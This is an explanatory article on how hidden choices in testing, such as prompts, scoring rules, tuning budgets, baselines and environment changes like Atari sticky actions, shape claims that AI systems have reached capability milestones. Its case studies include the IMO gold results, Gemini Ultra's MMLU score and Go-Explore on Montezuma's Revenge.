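# Researcher degrees of freedom in claims that an AI capability milestone has been reached

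## What a milestone claim is and why hidden choices matter to it

A milestone claim is a statement that an AI system has crossed a stated capability threshold under some test conditions. News about AI progress often consists of such claims, for example that a program has beaten the best human players at a game, passed a professional exam, or met someone's written definition of general AI. People usually leave out the conditions when they repeat the news. But whoever ran the test had to choose the settings, the time limit, how much help the system got, how many tries it had, and which humans to compare it with. Often another choice would have been just as defensible and would have led to a different headline. Psychologists named this problem "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011, and AI testing has its own version of it.

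### One claim, taken apart

On 21 July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which pre-university students try to solve six very hard problems worth 42 points in total. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points.

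The system was a special version of Google's Gemini model with extra training on theorem-proving data. Google also gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some general hints on tackling IMO problems to its instructions. It worked on many possible solutions in parallel before answering.

The conditions were close to a student's, with problems in ordinary language and a limit of 4.5 hours. A year earlier DeepMind had announced a "silver-medal standard" for a score of 28 points, but human experts had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The label "silver-medal standard" ignored the time limit, which a student would have to meet to win a medal.

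The threshold was a gold medal, which goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the score required depends on how that year's students do. The model was compared with those students, and the contest's coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, though, that the coordinators checked only the answers, not the system or process that produced them. The public therefore has to rely on Google's account for everything in the last two paragraphs.

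OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it had not entered the competition but had tested its model on the problems itself. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet. The threshold was also the same as Google's, but a different party vouched for the result.

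The line has since moved, and the same ambiguity has moved with it. In July 2026 Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) was the first AI to score 42 out of 42. A news agency report, GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, credited Huawei with a perfect score too. It also quoted an investor, Deedy Das, who had put the questions to four other leading models himself and reported 42 for every one of them. Xiaohongshu's own wording was careful: no language model had previously done it "under the IMO's official judging process". Take that phrase away and it is no longer obvious who was first. (Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.)

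### Three readings of the same sentence

"The AI has reached gold-medal standard" can mean that some set-up reached that standard once, that the system reaches it reliably, or that a user can expect that performance. The evidence from 2025 supports these claims to very different degrees.

Some AI set-up has indisputably reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) once. This may even have been possible with an ordinary released model. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) mentions a UCLA professor who reported getting the full gold-medal performance from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by building software around it, with no extra training. The professor had not preregistered the test, so no public plan fixed the choices beforehand.

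Reliability is harder to establish. Epoch AI regards it as the real achievement of the 2025 models, because each was allowed a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Five proofs are decent evidence, but a model that solved such problems only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

On 1 August 2025, Google released a version of Deep Think to subscribers paying $250 a month. Willison (2025), in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, quotes Google as saying that the medal-winning model takes hours over a problem, while the released one is faster and reached bronze level on the same exam in internal tests. Anyone who read the July headline and bought the August product got a different model with a lower score. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explicitly warns that the model it evaluated was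 not the one that won gold. Runs by outsiders like Das are much closer to the evidence needed to support the user's reading of the claim.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

A researcher degree of freedom is a choice in designing, running, analysing or reporting a study that could defensibly have been made differently and that can change the result. The term comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), who were worried in *False-Positive Psychology* about ordinary decisions such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. In about 30 articles from one leading journal, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too slow" if they exceeded 1,000 milliseconds, or 1,500, or 2,000, or 5,000, among other rules. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one supports their hypothesis.

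To see how much harm this does, they simulated experiments with no real effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so a single test on pure noise gives a false positive in 5% of cases. Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 random data sets for each scenario and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

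| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed test) | 5% |
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Measures and sample size | 14.4% |
| Measures, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
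| All four | 60.7% |

With *k* independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The four choices offer 3, 2, 3 and 4 options, which makes 72 possible analyses of one experiment if the options can be combined freely. These analyses overlap heavily, so they raise the chance of a false positive less than 72 independent tests would, but the 60.7% in the table is still about what 18 independent tests would give.

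They also produced a false result with real participants. They had students listen to one of several songs and reported that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger by their dates of birth, with a significant p-value of .040. The result depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was .33, far from significant. They had also checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Everything in their first write-up was true, but it left out a third song and a long list of other questions.

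The same mechanism applies to AI milestone claims. The result is noisy, there are several acceptable ways to produce it, everybody wants it to cross a threshold, and the report includes only the way that did. The 61% figure does not carry over, because milestone claims rarely rest on a significance test and nobody has a similar table for olympiad medals.

### No bad intent required

Pointing out these hidden choices is not an accusation of fraud. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) say they never thought the findings they doubted were fraudulent. Researchers they knew, themselves included, admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance, and thought this was wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". The simulations persuaded them that it was more like robbing a bank. The practice later became known as "p-hacking".

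*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) went further and argued that a researcher can run only one analysis and still have the problem. Let *y* be the data, φ the analysis choices (what to exclude, what to adjust for, which groups to compare) and *T* the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes *T*(*y*; φ). Another might try many choices and report the best result. In the intermediate case, the researcher runs a single test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), but the choices depend on how the data turned out. The researcher doesn't notice the alternatives, because with only one data set each choice looks like the only sensible one.

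Gelman and Loken's best example is a pair of studies on the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. Each team had a reason for its choice of days and found a significant effect. Gelman and Loken argue that other data could have led the same people, just as reasonably, to choose different days. They do not suggest that either team tried out several choices.

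The AI equivalent is probably debugging. A team's model might score 73% on an exam with a pass mark of 75%. Someone then reads the transcripts, notices that the software cut several answers off too early, raises the length limit, and reruns the test, and the model scores 76%. The fix is correct, but the team might not have read the transcripts if the first score had been 76%. Checking this selectively makes errors that lower the score more likely to be found than errors that raise it.

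Errors that favor the researchers' own result can also be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program that took the last answer option mentioned anywhere in a response, even though the prompt had asked for the answer on its own line. If a model answered and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program took an option from the explanation as the answer. On one test, this gave the model the researchers had trained a spurious advantage of 29.8 percentage points. They believed the result and wrote it up, then found the error and withdrew the result.

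### Where the choices sit in an AI test

Many of the older milestones come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and receives a numerical reward when something good happens. An episode is one play-through from start to finish. Before training, researchers set the hyperparameters, such as how strongly the agent adjusts after each experience and how much it explores. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The same method with a different seed produces a different agent, sometimes a much worse one.

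Tests of language models have other components. The prompt is the text the model receives. The harness, often called the scaffold, is the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and the form of its inputs. An attempt is one try at one problem, and a scoring rule turns the attempts into a score.

Even a simple exam leaves room for choice, just as the reaction-time cut-off did. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it. The programs word the instructions differently, and only some add a system message (standing instructions placed before the question). Their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its words, are 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

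Such choices can also lower a score. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a model developer, reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on a customer-service test through the company's own interface than through the standard one. A tester who used the standard interface would have understated what the model can do. A high score from a careful set-up may therefore be closer to the truth than a low one, but readers can judge that only if the report describes the set-up.

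### What the problem is not

People often confuse three other complaints about AI results with this one. Fraud means reporting things that did not happen. Contamination means that the model's training data included test questions or close copies, so the model may have remembered the answers. A test lacks validity when it measures something other than what people think it measures.

The main worry about the 2025 olympiad result was validity. Nobody has alleged fraud, and the problems were too new for contamination to be a serious concern. Epoch AI pointed to one coach's difficulty ratings for the six problems. The models solved the five rated between 5 and 25 and failed the one rated 50. An earlier Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring. Even with perfectly documented conditions, the medal would have been weak evidence of new mathematical ability.

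*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest list of such problems in AI. It describes more than forty practices, with examples of some, that can undermine a reported result but fall short of outright fraud, mostly in tests of language models on public benchmarks. It does not measure how common these practices are, and it is not evidence that any particular milestone claim is false.

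In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues take a similar view of researchers' motives to the psychologists, and think very few intend to cheat. Changing a performance measure halfway through a study is fine if there is a good reason and the paper gives it, but questionable if researchers do it to get the result they hoped for. However, a reader of a benchmark study cannot check when the researchers made their choices.

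### Why a threshold makes it worse

Suppose the choice of prompt moves a score from 74% to 76%, a difference of four questions on GPQA-Diamond. Hardly anyone would care about that difference if only the score were reported. But if the milestone is 75%, the choice of prompt determines whether it counts as reached.

Differences of that size are common. When Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Most of that spread may therefore be noise, but noise alone can carry a model over a milestone's threshold. If a model's long-run average is two points below the threshold and its scores have a standard deviation of two points (an invented figure, but plausible given that range), a single run crosses the threshold 16% of the time. If the team tries five set-ups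 that make no real difference and reports the best score, that score crosses the threshold 58% of the time.

Missing results can do the same. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 programming tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of the 477 tasks scores 66.8% if the missing 23 count as failures. Either figure is defensible, and a milestone threshold could fall between them.

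Being "first" or "best" is also a threshold, and it is sensitive to choices such as the prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied six small embedding models (models that turn text into numbers for search and comparison) and found that choosing the prompts could put any of them in first place, including those that came last under the default prompt. The prompts were picked adversarially, so this is the extreme case, but a single developer who optimised only its own prompt could still move up several places.

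Hidden choices matter little when a system clears the threshold by a wide margin. Gelman and Loken write that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem in psychology if real differences were large and measurement error was small. But milestone claims tend to come when the margin is thin, because people announce a milestone the first time a system crosses the threshold. Google's 35 points in 2025 were just enough for gold, so losing one point for a gap in any of the five proofs would have reduced the result to silver.

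## Unreported tuning of settings, prompts and scoring

The easiest way to move a system from just below a threshold to just above it is to tune the set-up. Tuning means trying several settings, such as hyperparameters, prompts or rules for extracting the answer, and keeping those that score best. Nearly everyone who tests AI systems does some tuning. It distorts a milestone claim when readers cannot tell how much tuning the system received, or whether the rival system received any.

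### Tuned gains and lucky runs

Tuning is easy to confuse with running one set-up many times and reporting the best score. On a rerun, a 76% that was due to luck will probably drop, whereas one due to a better prompt will stay at about 76%. But a rerun uses the same questions, so it cannot show whether the prompt would help on others.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested several small mathematics models on the AIME, an American school competition, averaging ten runs per model. One, LIMR, is a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family with extra reinforcement learning. The extra training raised its score from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 30 questions from 2024, but on the 2025 questions the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%.

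The ten-point gain on the 2024 questions was real, since luck is unlikely to move a ten-run average that far, but it was specific to those questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which developers keep whatever works on a familiar test. Contamination could produce the same pattern, so these numbers don't prove that anyone tuned on the test.

### How the choice inflates a score

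Suppose a team writes ten prompts, and a model would score exactly 75% with each of them on an endless supply of exam questions. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the scores will not all be 75%, because each wording happens to help with some questions and hurt with others. Since the prompts are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one that happens to fit these 198 questions best.

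With 198 questions, *e*ᵢ has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. If the ten values were independent, the best would average about 4.7 points above the truth, so the team would report nearly 80%. On new questions, the winning prompt would score 75% on average. Real prompts mostly get the same questions right and wrong, which reduces the inflation but does not eliminate it.

The standard protection is to choose the prompt on a separate set of validation questions and run only the winner on the test questions, so that no prompt is chosen because it happens to fit the test. This protection fails if the team sees a disappointing test score and tries another prompt, because it is then using the test questions for validation.

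Comparisons have a second weakness, which validation questions do not fix. Researchers usually compare a new method with a baseline, an existing method that they often run themselves. Suppose the two methods are equally good and careful tuning adds five points to either. A team that tunes only the new method will find a five-point improvement, and that improvement will hold up on fresh questions too. Both scores are accurate, but the difference between them comes entirely from the unequal tuning.

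### What reinforcement learning researchers found

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much the choice of settings matters when an agent learns to control a simulated robot. They varied one setting at a time and averaged five training runs for each. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, scored 2,201 on a running task called HalfCheetah when its network had two layers of 64 units, but −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Both sizes were common in the literature. Henderson and colleagues note that the larger network may need other settings adjusted to match. A team that copied the size without those adjustments would have had a very weak baseline.

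They also ran an older algorithm, TRPO, from three public code bases with the same main settings:

| Code base for TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| The inventors' original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

A researcher could have compared PPO's score of 2,201 on HalfCheetah with a TRPO score of 205 and claimed a tenfold improvement. With the original TRPO code, the difference is smaller than PPO's standard error of 323. The OpenAI code was the worst of the three on HalfCheetah but the best on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, so no single code base is the correct one to require. Henderson and colleagues recommend tuning a baseline until it at least matches the performance originally reported for it. They also found that papers often omitted the range of hyperparameter values tried.

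### Reporting the tuning budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more exact remedy, which is to report the score expected from a given amount of tuning instead of the single best score. The method assumes random search, in which each trial draws its settings at random from a stated range.

If a team runs *n* trials, the best one scores *v* or less only if all *n* do. The probability of that is P(V ≤ *v*)ⁿ, where V is the score of one trial. Subtracting the probability that the best score is strictly below *v* leaves the probability that it is exactly *v*. The expected best score is then

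E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* · (P(V ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(V < *v*)ⁿ),

with the sum running over all scores *v*. The team estimates P(V ≤ *v*) as the share of its trials that scored *v* or less, so it needs no extra experiments.

If four trials score 60, 62, 65 and 73, the formula gives 65 for *n* = 1, which is the plain average, 67.6 for *n* = 2 and 70.3 for *n* = 4. Readers of a paper that reports only the 73 can't tell that someone with time for one trial should expect 65.

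The estimate of 70.3 is somewhat low because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is biased, and derived an unbiased one. The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that the two biased estimators among the three they compared led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. Both biased and unbiased estimates are much more informative than the maximum alone.

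Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many tuning trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression scored higher with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network scored higher with more.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning some published scores had probably required. One paper had proposed a model called DGEM for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and reported that it beat three others. The simplest of those needed about 2 trials of randomly chosen settings to reach its published score, while DGEM needed about 20. With many trials, every model did substantially better than its published score. The original paper had not described its search, so Dodge and colleagues had to guess reasonable ranges for the settings,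 and other ranges would give other estimates.

It was normal not to report how many settings had been tried. Of fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best-performing settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched.

### Gemini Ultra and the human-expert line

In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model was the first to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to biology. The exam's creators put expert performance at 89.8%. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, according to the Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

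At the time, evaluators usually ran MMLU by putting five worked examples in the prompt and taking the model's answer. Tested that way, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. For the headline figure, the model wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question, each ending in an answer. If enough of the 32 agreed, their answer counted. Otherwise, the procedure discarded them all and used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. Google's team called this last step "uncertainty routing" and used validation questions to choose the required level of agreement.

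The report also has figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest rival:

| Procedure on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoning chains | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra scores above the expert level in one of the four rows, and GPT-4 is ahead in the other three. Using 32 chains raised Gemini's score by only one point. Routing raised it by another five but did not raise GPT-4's, so routing is hardly a neutral way to compare the two models.

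Google disclosed most of this. The main results table lists the 83.7% directly under the 90.04%, and using validation questions to choose the required level of agreement was good practice. Neither shows how the team came to prefer routing over plain majority voting. That choice matters more because it determined whether there was a milestone to announce. It is true that some procedure gets Gemini Ultra past 89.8%, but the claim that it had reached expert level on the exam depended on which procedure was used.

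Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded within days. On 12 December its *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) reported that GPT-4 could reach 90.10% on MMLU with a better prompting procedure, and that the whole exercise had taken "just a couple of days". GPT-4 thus took the record without any change to the model. Microsoft started from Medprompt, a procedure it had developed for medical exams, which combines several answers to each question. Medprompt scored 89.1% with 5 calls to the model and 89.56% with 20, just under the expert line. Microsoft then got GPT-4 over the line by extending Medprompt specifically for MMLU. The extension relied on confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to the public, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced the result.

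MMLU is no longer a frontier benchmark. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tested 31 recent models, groups it with a grade-school science test as one of the "easier datasets". Companies still advertise it, though. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted the tests that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 announcements, and MMLU was among the 15 most popular of 231. They also found that 63% of the tests were highlighted by only one developer, so no other developer's announcement gives a score to compare.

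### Identical weights, different scores

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested a Qwen model on a fixed sample of 1,000 MMLU questions. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stayed the same, while the prompt format and the scoring path varied. The scoring path is how the software turns the model's output into a mark. One path takes the letter the model chose from its written reply. Another takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates as the most probable next word, without having it write a reply.

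The first path gave 77.2% without worked examples and 75.2% with five. The second gave 75.8%, but when Verma used it with chat formatting, the score was 21.1%, worse than guessing. The scoring failed because the software looked for the answer letter at the very start of the reply, and with chat formatting the letter was not always there.

Among the paths that worked, MMLU scores varied by two points, so taste alone does not explain the 55-point range. Most people would notice that 21.1% was absurd, but the same mismatch lowered a Llama model's score by 12.6 points and a Mistral model's by 1.6, and those losses are much easier to miss.

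Verma also found that one fixed set of written answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems scored 90.4%, 87.9% or 54.6%, depending on the rule for finding the final answer. The lowest-scoring rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. On the same problems, raising the limit on answer length from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 1,024 raised the score from 51.6% to 93.2%, because the shorter limit cut off more than half the answers.

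The order of the worked examples can also change the score, though this is less obvious. Verma tried five orders of the same five examples on MMLU with a small Qwen model and got scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. The original order gave the lowest score, and a tester who kept it would have seen no error message indicating a problem. Five orders and one model are too few to establish what is typical.

Settings that many reports treat as routine details can also change scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models and found differences of up to 15 points, even after averaging over repeated runs. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed AIME scores by up to 8 points. These figures are upper ends, because the AIME has so few questions that each is worth 3.3 points. Scores on larger tests should be steadier.

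Epoch AI found that the biggest source of variation in scores for open models was the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. It ran the same models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and counted technical errors as wrong answers. Some providers cut answers off below the length they advertised, and others rejected requests. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so three supposedly different levels scored the same. Newer models, the ones people make milestone claims about, were affected more. However, Epoch AI reports that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs.

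### Undertuned baselines

Most of these faults lower a score, and a team has much less reason to look for them in a baseline than in its own model.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on improving the reasoning of language models with reinforcement learning. One of these, "Spurious Rewards", reported that rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the model before training with official figures or standardised tests of the same model. Most of the papers had reported a starting score that was far too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested.

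"Spurious Rewards" reported a starting score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Better testing alone could therefore account for about 15 of the 21 points gained, and the training may mainly have taught the model to put its answers in the expected format.

Chandak and colleagues compared published figures but did not retest the trained models. If a better test set-up would have raised the scores after training by 15 points too, the reported gain would remain. Their reanalysis therefore shows that the papers' evidence was inadequate, but it doesn't establish that the methods don't work.

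Hochlehnert and colleagues retested trained models and their starting points under the same set-up, with mixed results. Most of the reinforcement-learning variants of one small DeepSeek model showed no significant improvement, including one whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%. Another variant, DeepScaleR, improved by about eight points on both years' AIME exams. Reinforcement learning on base Qwen models produced solid gains on MATH-500, in one case from 64.3% to 79.4%.

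*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case. Reasoning models are usually trained on worked solutions first and then with reinforcement learning. A series of papers had claimed that mixing the two stages works better. Limozin and colleagues traced part of the advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training program, which silently discarded most of the data in each step under certain memory settings. The new methods ran on other software, so the bug affected only the standard-recipe baselines. Fixing it and a smaller bug raised the average score of the first stage from 48.3 to 54.0.

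One of the papers had a different problem, ordinary undertuning of its baseline. Its team had trained the baseline at a tenth of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that other groups used. When Limozin and colleagues switched to the other groups' settings, the baseline gained 5.5 points and the new method's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. With the second stage added, the old recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. The mixed method kept a small lead on tests outside mathematics.

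Several teams reused the same faulty baseline, and it gave them all the answer they were hoping for.

### Tuning as legitimate engineering

Developers can defend tuning as part of building a system that works. An untuned test can also badly understate what a model can do, as the cut-off answers show, and testing every model at the same temperature favours the models which that temperature suits. Hochlehnert and colleagues themselves recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model and then keeping it fixed across tasks.

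Medprompt is a good example of open tuning. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning*, the study that introduced it, describes how the researchers controlled for overfitting while developing the prompts. The procedure then raised GPT-4's score on MMLU, most of which is unrelated to medicine, and this is better evidence of a real improvement than any rerun of the medical exams would have been.

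Good tuning can go out of date. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that OpenAI's later o1-preview model, with no special prompting, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt on medical problems, and that adding worked examples to the prompt made o1-preview perform worse. A prompt that improves one model's performance may worsen another's, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

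The reply succeeds for claims that some set-up can reach a score. It is much weaker when the claim is that one model beats another, or that users will get the advertised performance. For tuning to be harmless in those cases, a report has to disclose:

- the full set-up, including the prompt, the order of any worked examples, the sampling settings, the scoring rule, the provider, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit;
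- how many set-ups the team tried, over what range, and how it chose among them;
- which questions it used for choosing, and whether it changed anything after seeing test scores;
- how much tuning the baseline got, and whether its score matches the best published figure for the same model;
- the score under an ordinary set-up, next to the tuned one.

Google's report met the last of these for MMLU, so outsiders could immediately see how it obtained the 90% score. The number of set-ups tried is harder to establish. Dodge and colleagues point out that researchers start from ranges that earlier work has already narrowed, so a count of trials leaves out the years of tuning behind a popular method. A team can also forget, or decline to count, the prompts it tried informally before the "real" experiment, and readers cannot check.

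## Changing the environment: how Montezuma's Revenge was "solved"

A score can also rise because the task has become easier. An environment change is any difference in rules, randomness, resets or time limits between the tested task and the task named in the claim. Unlike tuning, which fits the system to the task, an environment change alters the task but keeps its name, so readers who know only the name have no reason to suspect a change.

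The best-documented case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s. On 26 November 2018, Uber's AI laboratory announced that its new algorithm, Go-Explore, had solved the game. Critics objected the same day that Go-Explore had not been tested on the same game as rival algorithms, and the team kept producing results in response until 2021.

### Why Atari games need added randomness

Researchers usually test agents on Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator (software that imitates the old console) with dozens of games. The console had no source of randomness, so a game always starts in the same state and the same moves always have the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorising one good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

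*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an agent called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN, the neural-network agent that had made Atari a popular test of AI. An earlier study, using a different test procedure, found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

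The usual protection was random no-ops, which meant making the agent begin each game with a random number of commands to do nothing, from 0 to 30. Enemies and traps often run on a timer, so the game is in a slightly different state when the agent takes over. But this gives only 31 possible starts, and after that the game is as predictable as before. In Freeway, no-ops have no effect. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule.

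They proposed sticky actions instead. If the agent chooses action *a* at time *t*, the action *A*ₜ that the game actually carries out is

*A*ₜ = *a* with probability 1 − *p*, and *A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ with probability *p*.

With their setting of *p* = 0.25, a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and later than that about 6% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or roughly 6 milliseconds. A player who watches the screen can adjust to these delays, but one who replays a memorised sequence cannot. If the sequence contains 100 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion.

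With sticky actions, the Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. The Brute went from about twice DQN's score to about a tenth of it.

### How Go-Explore works

Montezuma's Revenge is hard because a player often has to make hundreds of precise moves before earning any points. Most agents learn from rewards, so they rarely leave the first room. The best earlier algorithm, OpenAI's Random Network Distillation (RND), gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It averaged 11,347 points and finished the first level in one of ten runs.

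Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, divided the problem into two phases. In the first, the algorithm builds an archive of the situations it has reached and the moves that led to each one. It shrinks every screen image to 11 by 8 grey squares in eight shades and treats images that then look identical as one "cell". It repeats four steps:

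1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Go back to it by loading a saved copy of the game, as a human player might reload a saved game.
3. Explore from there with random moves.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new route is better.

This phase uses no neural network. Because the game is deterministic, the algorithm could also have returned to a cell by replaying the stored moves, but loading saved states let it finish the first level 45 times faster. It finished that level in 65% of runs.

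The first phase produces only lists of moves, which are as brittle as the Brute's. In the second phase, which the team called robustification, a neural network learns to do at least as well while reacting to the screen. The team adopted a method that OpenAI researchers had used to train an agent from a single human demonstration. The network starts near the end of a recorded run and practises until it matches the recording's score from there. The starting point then moves earlier in small steps until it reaches the beginning of the game. The team added random no-ops during this training.

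The resulting networks averaged 35,410 points, slightly more than human experts' 34,900. A second version defined its cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, using hand-written code to read these off the screen. On average, it scored 469,209 points and finished 29 levels. Because the levels from the third onward are nearly identical, Lehman and colleagues declared the entire game solved.

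### Four choices in dispute

Alex Irpan, who blogs about reinforcement learning, published the most detailed early criticism on the day of the announcement. It covers four separate choices.

The game contained no randomness during exploration, so any sequence of actions that had worked once would always work again. RND, by contrast, had to learn with sticky actions, which sometimes repeated its previous move instead of the one it had chosen.

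Go-Explore could also reset the game to any state it had visited. Resets are separate from determinism, since an agent can load a saved game and then face random disturbances, or replay moves in a deterministic game without loading a save. Go-Explore used resets in both phases. In the first phase they only saved time, but the training method in the second depended on them because the network starts practicing partway through a run. Irpan pointed to research on simulated robots in which a wider range of starting states improved results more than almost any change of algorithm.

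The final test used no-ops, whereas the RND score it was compared with came from a test with sticky actions. Irpan thought this was bad but easy to fix.

Irpan was least worried about the hand-coded information, since the version without it had also beaten the record. But the claim to have "solved" the entire game depends on the version with that information. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the team's first full paper, reports that all five networks trained without the information finished level 1, but only one also finished level 2.

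The change to the time limit attracted less attention. The standard test software stops a game after 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. Lehman and colleagues raised the limit to see what their best agents could do, and reported scores above 2 million, compared with a human world record of 1,219,200. They don't say whether the average of 469,209 also depended on the longer limit.

### Six averages for one algorithm

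The team responded quickly. On 3 December it added a note to the announcement with results from testing the existing networks under sticky actions, which had not been part of their training. On 12 December it added results for networks trained with sticky actions in the second phase.

| Average score on Montezuma's Revenge | Trained and tested with no-ops | Same networks, tested with sticky actions | Second phase and test with sticky actions |
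|---|---|---|---|
| Without hand-coded information | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| With hand-coded information | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |

All six averages beat RND's 11,347, so the claim to a record still held when the test changed. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the highest average is 24 times the lowest.

Without hand-coded information, sticky actions reduced the original networks' score by 45%, and practice recovered nearly all of the loss. The networks had evidently relied to some extent on the game's predictability, though this wasn't necessary for a similar score. With hand-coded information, the score fell by 85%. These agents play for much longer, which probably gives a badly timed repeated action more opportunities to kill them. Practice brought them back to 60% of the original score.

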